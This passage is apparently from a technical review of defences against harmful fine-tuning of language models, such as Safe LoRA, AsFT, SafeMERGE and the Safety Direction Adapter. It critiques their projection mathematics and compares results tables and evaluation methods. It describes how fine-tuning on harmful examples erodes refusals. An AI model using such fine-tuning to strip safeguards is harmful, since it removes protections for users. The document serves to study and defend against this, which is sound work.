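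| Gemma, mixture | 3.803 | 2.209 | 50.0% | 46.5% |

The best-known harmfulness score, 1.055, comes from a run in which the team projected every adapted matrix. The model had learned nothing worth keeping from the harmful examples, so undoing the fine-tuning completely would have been a perfect defence. The projection seems to have come close to doing that. The original Llama 2 model scored 1.058 for harmfulness and 6.31 on MT-Bench, and it failed to refuse 3.03% of harmful requests, the same share as the repaired model.

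The mixture is a harder test because it also teaches a useful skill. Llama 2 scored only 34% on the summaries before fine-tuning. With τ at 0.35, Safe LoRA projected 7 of the 64 adapted matrices (11%). This preserved nearly all of the gain in summarising and reduced harmfulness to about that of a model trained on the summaries alone, which scored 1.27. For Llama 3, the team projected about 35% of the matrices, which they attribute to weaker alignment in the original model, since that would make V a poorer guide. Projection removed much less of the harm from Gemma, and 32% of its answers still contained no refusal.

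### What the formulas do to an update

The query and value matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama 2 7B are square, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. If a square V has an inverse, the exact projector simplifies:

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V · V⁻¹ · (Vᵀ)⁻¹ · Vᵀ = I

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. The projector keeps whatever lies in V's output directions, and if V is invertible, those include every direction. The cosine similarity would also be exactly 1 for every layer, so no threshold below 1 would select any of them.

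A real V may fall slightly short of full rank, but this would have little effect on the projection. The DPO update to Tülu 3 8B had 99.8% of the maximum rank. At that level, the projector would discard about 8 of 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 0.2% of an update spread evenly over them.

The exact projector should therefore have left the scores of the model fine-tuned on harmful examples unchanged, at 4.66 for harmfulness and 4.54 on MT-Bench. Hsu and colleagues report 1.18 and 5.96, so their program must have computed something other than the identity. This could happen in at least two ways.

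One possible explanation is rounding error. Multiplying Vᵀ by V squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values. If that ratio is 10,000 in V, it is 100 million in VᵀV, which is too large for a format with about seven significant digits. The computed inverse would then contain large errors, and the final matrix could be far from the identity. The program may instead have used a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that ignores singular values below some cut-off. That would give a genuine projector onto V's stronger directions and delete the rest of the update. Measuring the computed matrix's rank and its distance from the identity would help distinguish the two explanations.

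The faster version has a different problem, since it isn't a projector at all. Take V = diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then VVᵀ is diag(4, 1), ‖V‖ is √5, and

C = diag(1.79, 0.45)

C multiplies the first row of an update by 1.79 and the second by 0.45. A projector onto the column space of V would leave the update unchanged, because V is invertible. Applying a projector twice has the same effect as applying it once, but applying C twice multiplies the rows by 3.2 and 0.2.

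The result also depends on the size of V. The matrix diag(0.02, 0.01) has the same directions as diag(2, 1), but it gives a C of diag(0.018, 0.0045), which nearly erases the update. For any square V, the average of the factors by which C scales an update equals the root-mean-square size of V's entries. If post-training changed a typical weight by 0.001, C would on average shrink an update to about a thousandth of its size, and only the part along V's strongest directions would keep much more.

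This would explain why projecting every matrix returned Llama 2 to its original scores. The same thing happened when the team trained all the weights on the harmful examples and then applied C to the whole change, with harmfulness falling from 4.71 to 1.05 and the failure rate again at 3.03%. The same explanation would also account for why the base model worked as well as a deliberately unsafe one. If C erases most of the update, the choice of V matters little, so the match is weak evidence that the two versions of V contain the same safety information.

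The selection step may still be useful. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the size of an update, so the threshold selects matrices whose updates lie mostly outside V's leading directions. In the mixture experiment, changing only 7 of these matrices halved the harmfulness score. Setting the same 7 updates to zero would test whether C adds anything beyond deletion. Deleting 7 updates at random would test whether using V to choose them works better than chance.

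### Whether the leading directions of V are specific to safety

A projector that keeps only some of V's directions can discard a substantial part of an update. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) used the k leading singular directions on the output side, with the same formula as LoX.

They computed V for Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful answers. After training, they replaced each weight change with its projection. They measured useful learning by accuracy on school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

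The experiment had two controls. One used k of V's singular directions picked at random, and the other used the leading directions of a random matrix of the same shape. Projecting onto V's leading directions kept about the same share of the update's squared length as either control, and in all three cases that share grew in proportion to k. This held for both useful and harmful updates, so neither was concentrated in V's leading directions.

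The pieces had different effects on behaviour despite their similar size. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows the share of the full change in each score that remained when the projection kept a quarter of the directions. The random columns use directions picked from V.

| Model | Mathematics gain, leading | Mathematics gain, random | Harm increase, leading | Harm increase, random |
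|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, because any change along them has a large effect on the model. The two smallest models fit this description best. In the other three, the leading directions favoured harmful learning by a wider margin, although the accuracy scores are rounded and one hundredth of a point equals 14% of the gain for Qwen 2.5 7B. Either way, the result contradicts the premise of Safe LoRA, because keeping the part of an update that lies along V's leading directions preserved more of the harm than keeping a random part of the same size.

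Removing those directions instead did not selectively filter out harm, despite the tilt towards harm in the larger models. The team trained the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, and kept only the part of the update at right angles to V's leading directions. Mathematics accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Compared with removing random directions, removing the leading ones lowered accuracy more and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

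The researchers also looked for a safety subspace elsewhere in the weights by measuring the overlap between the main directions of different updates. If safety had its own region, the alignment update and the harmful update should have overlapped most, since both affect safety. This pair was not the closest in any layer of any model. The useful and harmful updates overlapped more, perhaps partly because the team had made both with the same training settings. In models that the team itself had trained on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with the useful update than with the harmful one, which shared training settings can't explain.

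The main finding also held when the team projected single layers of the smallest Qwen model, and when they made a safe Llama 3.2 1B with DPO instead of supervised training. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed level in the two models checked, and refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6%, so the changes in harmfulness didn't come from damaged or over-cautious models.

These experiments weaken the explanation for why Safe LoRA works more than they weaken the evidence of its measured effect. Ponkshe and colleagues did not use Safe LoRA's matrix C or its similarity-based choice of layers. They also tested only linear subspaces, so safety could still occupy a separate region with a more complicated shape.

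### The case for subspace methods

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give evidence for the approach in *AsFT*. They moved Llama 2's weights in chosen directions and measured when safety broke down. The model stayed safe over a long distance along V but quickly became unsafe in a direction learned from harmful data. They describe the safe region as a narrow basin, long in the direction of V and steep at the sides. If this is right, a method can protect safety by keeping updates along V, even if V also contains general learning.

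AsFT does this during fine-tuning, by adding a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task + λ · ‖ (I − Ĉ) ΔW ‖²

The matrix I − Ĉ should pick out the part of the update at right angles to V, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The team compared AsFT with ordinary LoRA and Safe LoRA on 1,000 examples, up to 20% of them harmful. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to new harmful requests.

| Harmful share of training data | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
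|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 16.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 17.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 15% | 24.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.0 |

Both defences clearly reduced harm. AsFT had a lower average than Safe LoRA, 4.1% against 6.8%, but the gap comes entirely from the last row, and the two were about equal over the first four. AsFT was also more accurate on the new task, scoring 83.8%, against 81.0% for Safe LoRA and 83.3% for ordinary LoRA.

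The evidence for the basin is weaker than these results. Yang and colleagues report that harmful updates have an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 with V, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and conclude that harmful updates avoid V. But the cosine similarity between two independent random changes to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix typically has a magnitude of about 0.0002. By that standard, 0.0006 isn't unusually small and 0.0085 is unexpectedly large, so the comparison needs an explanation of how the team obtained the random figure.

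A direction can't be dangerous just because it is at right angles to V. Nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to V, and earlier work that AsFT builds on found that models stay safe under moderate changes in random directions. The steep side of the basin is a direction found by training on harmful data, so safety should be expected to fall quickly along it.

AsFT's formula also contains the exact projector, Ĉ. When V is square and invertible, I − Ĉ is zero, so the penalty disappears and leaves ordinary fine-tuning. AsFT's results differ from those of ordinary fine-tuning, so its code must again have computed something else. If the code used Safe LoRA's faster matrix, C, with a small V, then I − C would be close to I, and the penalty would limit the size of the update in almost every direction. Lisa, another defence in the same comparison, limits drift from the aligned model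 without using V, and models trained with it still gave unsafe answers 14.5% of the time on average. This suggests that limiting drift alone may not be enough, but a fair test would need a plain size penalty of matching strength.

### Measuring safety after fine-tuning

Comparisons between defences also depend on how researchers score the answers. Hsu and colleagues used GPT-4's harmfulness ratings and a simpler test that counted an answer as harmful if it contained no phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The two measures could rank models differently. Llama 2 trained on Alpaca had a lower harmfulness rating than Llama 2 trained on the contaminated summaries (2.25 against 2.63), but the phrase test counted its answers to 87% of harmful requests as harmful, compared with 45% for the other model.

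In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) retested Safe LoRA on two Llama and two Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on harmless tasks whose answers a program could check, varied the LoRA settings and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They gave every checkpoint 1,840 unsafe prompts from four collections and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to assess the answers.

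Some fine-tuned models no longer gave meaningful answers to the prompts. Answers in the ARC science dataset are single letters, and those in BoolQ are "True" or "False". After training on these, a model might respond to a request for help with a crime with only "FALSE". Llama Guard labelled many such answers unsafe, although they gave no help. Harmfulness scores tended to rise as the text became less coherent, so the classifier was counting a loss of ability as a loss of safety. The researchers recommend always reporting perplexity alongside harmfulness scores to check coherence.

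The choice of prompts could also reverse a conclusion. After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, it was safer than the original model on one set of prompts and less safe on another. Safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the training data and then improved, and by the end both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before. A study that stopped after one pass would therefore overstate the lasting damage.

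For a fair comparison of LoRA and Safe LoRA, the table uses the most accurate checkpoint of each.

| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Judged harmful, LoRA | Judged harmful, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, BoolQ | 87.3% | 86.6% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
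| Qwen 3 4B, ARC | 86.9% | 85.9% | 48.7% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B, mathematics | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B, science | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

Safe LoRA lowered the harmfulness score in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task and raised it in 5, though two of these differences were negligible. The largest apparent improvement, for Qwen 3 4B on ARC, may partly reflect a return to coherent answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also list the Safe LoRA checkpoint with the lowest harmfulness score for each combination. Those scores look better, but the checkpoints were selected from many using the safety test itself, and ordinary LoRA checkpoints were not selected this way.

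### Which reference each method needs

The defences differ in what a user needs to apply them. Two more recent ones either require more than Safe LoRA does or don't use the base model.

| Method | When it acts | Reference weights | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | After fine-tuning | Base and instruct | None |
| AsFT | During fine-tuning | Base and instruct | None |
| SafeMERGE | After fine-tuning | Base, instruct and a separate safety LoRA | Safety examples to train that LoRA |
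| Safety Direction Adapter | After fine-tuning | Instruct only | Harmful and harmless prompts |

SafeMERGE uses V only to choose layers. As Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, describe it, the method applies Safe LoRA's similarity test and then blends each selected update with one from a model trained on safe answers:

ΔW_merged = α · ΔW_task + (1 − α) · ΔW_safe

The team trained this safe model on 100 to 2,500 public examples, and users can reuse it for later tasks. After Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was fine-tuned on school mathematics, 28.3% of its answers to a set of harmful prompts were unsafe. Safe LoRA reduced this to 15.1%, RESTA to 11.9% and SafeMERGE to 8.8%. SafeMERGE also had the highest accuracy of the three, at 78.5%, compared with 74.2% for RESTA and 78.2% for the fine-tuned model.

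The original instruct model gave unsafe answers to 11.3% of those prompts, so SafeMERGE did more than restore lost safety. The extra safety must have come from the new examples. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data, without using V, reduced the rate to 12.5%. V may still have been useful for choosing the layers, since a version that selected them by distance instead of cosine similarity reduced accuracy to 42.1%. Merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a more direct test. Djuhera and colleagues did not test prompts designed to get round refusals.

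The reference can also be a model's internal states instead of its weights. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found that limiting the distance between weights does not by itself preserve refusals, so they keep the final hidden states for harmful prompts close to those of the aligned model.

The Safety Direction Adapter, from Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, also starts from hidden states but turns them into a change in weights. It records the instruct model's average hidden state for harmful prompts, subtracts the average for harmless ones and scales the result to length 1. The resulting direction, v, defines a rank-1 addition to a matrix W:

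ΔW = λ · v · (vᵀW)

This multiplies the part of the layer's output along v by 1 + λ. If v is (1, 0), λ is 0.2 and the output was (3, 4), it becomes (3.6, 4). Because v has length 1, vvᵀ is a projector, unlike Safe LoRA's C. The user computes v once from an instruct model and can then add the patch to any model fine-tuned from it. This works even when the developer has not released a base model, as with Qwen 3 32B.

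The method doesn't need the kind of safety subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues failed to find. They accept that a given checkpoint can have directions in its hidden states that strongly affect refusal, but they dispute the further assumption that such directions are specific to safety and survive fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi's measurements also give reason for caution about this assumption, since the cosine similarity between the refusal directions of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and its relatives ranged from 0.18 to 1.00.

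They tested the patch on eight related public models. Higher scores are better in every column of the table, so a high score in the third column means fewer refusals of harmless prompts.

| Model | Safety | Refusing cyber misuse | Accepting harmless prompts | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Eight relatives, unpatched | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
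| With Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |

The eight models include Meta's base model, which was never instruction-tuned. Excluding it reduces the average safety gap between the instruct model and its relatives from 4.9 points to 3.1. The patch raised average safety above the instruct model's level, but lowered the average of the four scores for three of the eight models. RESTA matched the patch's overall gain, with a smaller improvement in safety but fewer refusals of harmless prompts.

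The size of the safety gain is uncertain because the three language models that judged each answer all agreed on only 22.4% of answers. Relying on a single judge could turn the measured gain into a loss. The prompts used to compute v also came from the same collections as the test prompts, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of request. On four models related to Qwen 3.5 27B, the patch raised the safety score from 52.7 to 58.3 but lowered the score for accepting harmless prompts from 41.1 to 33.5.
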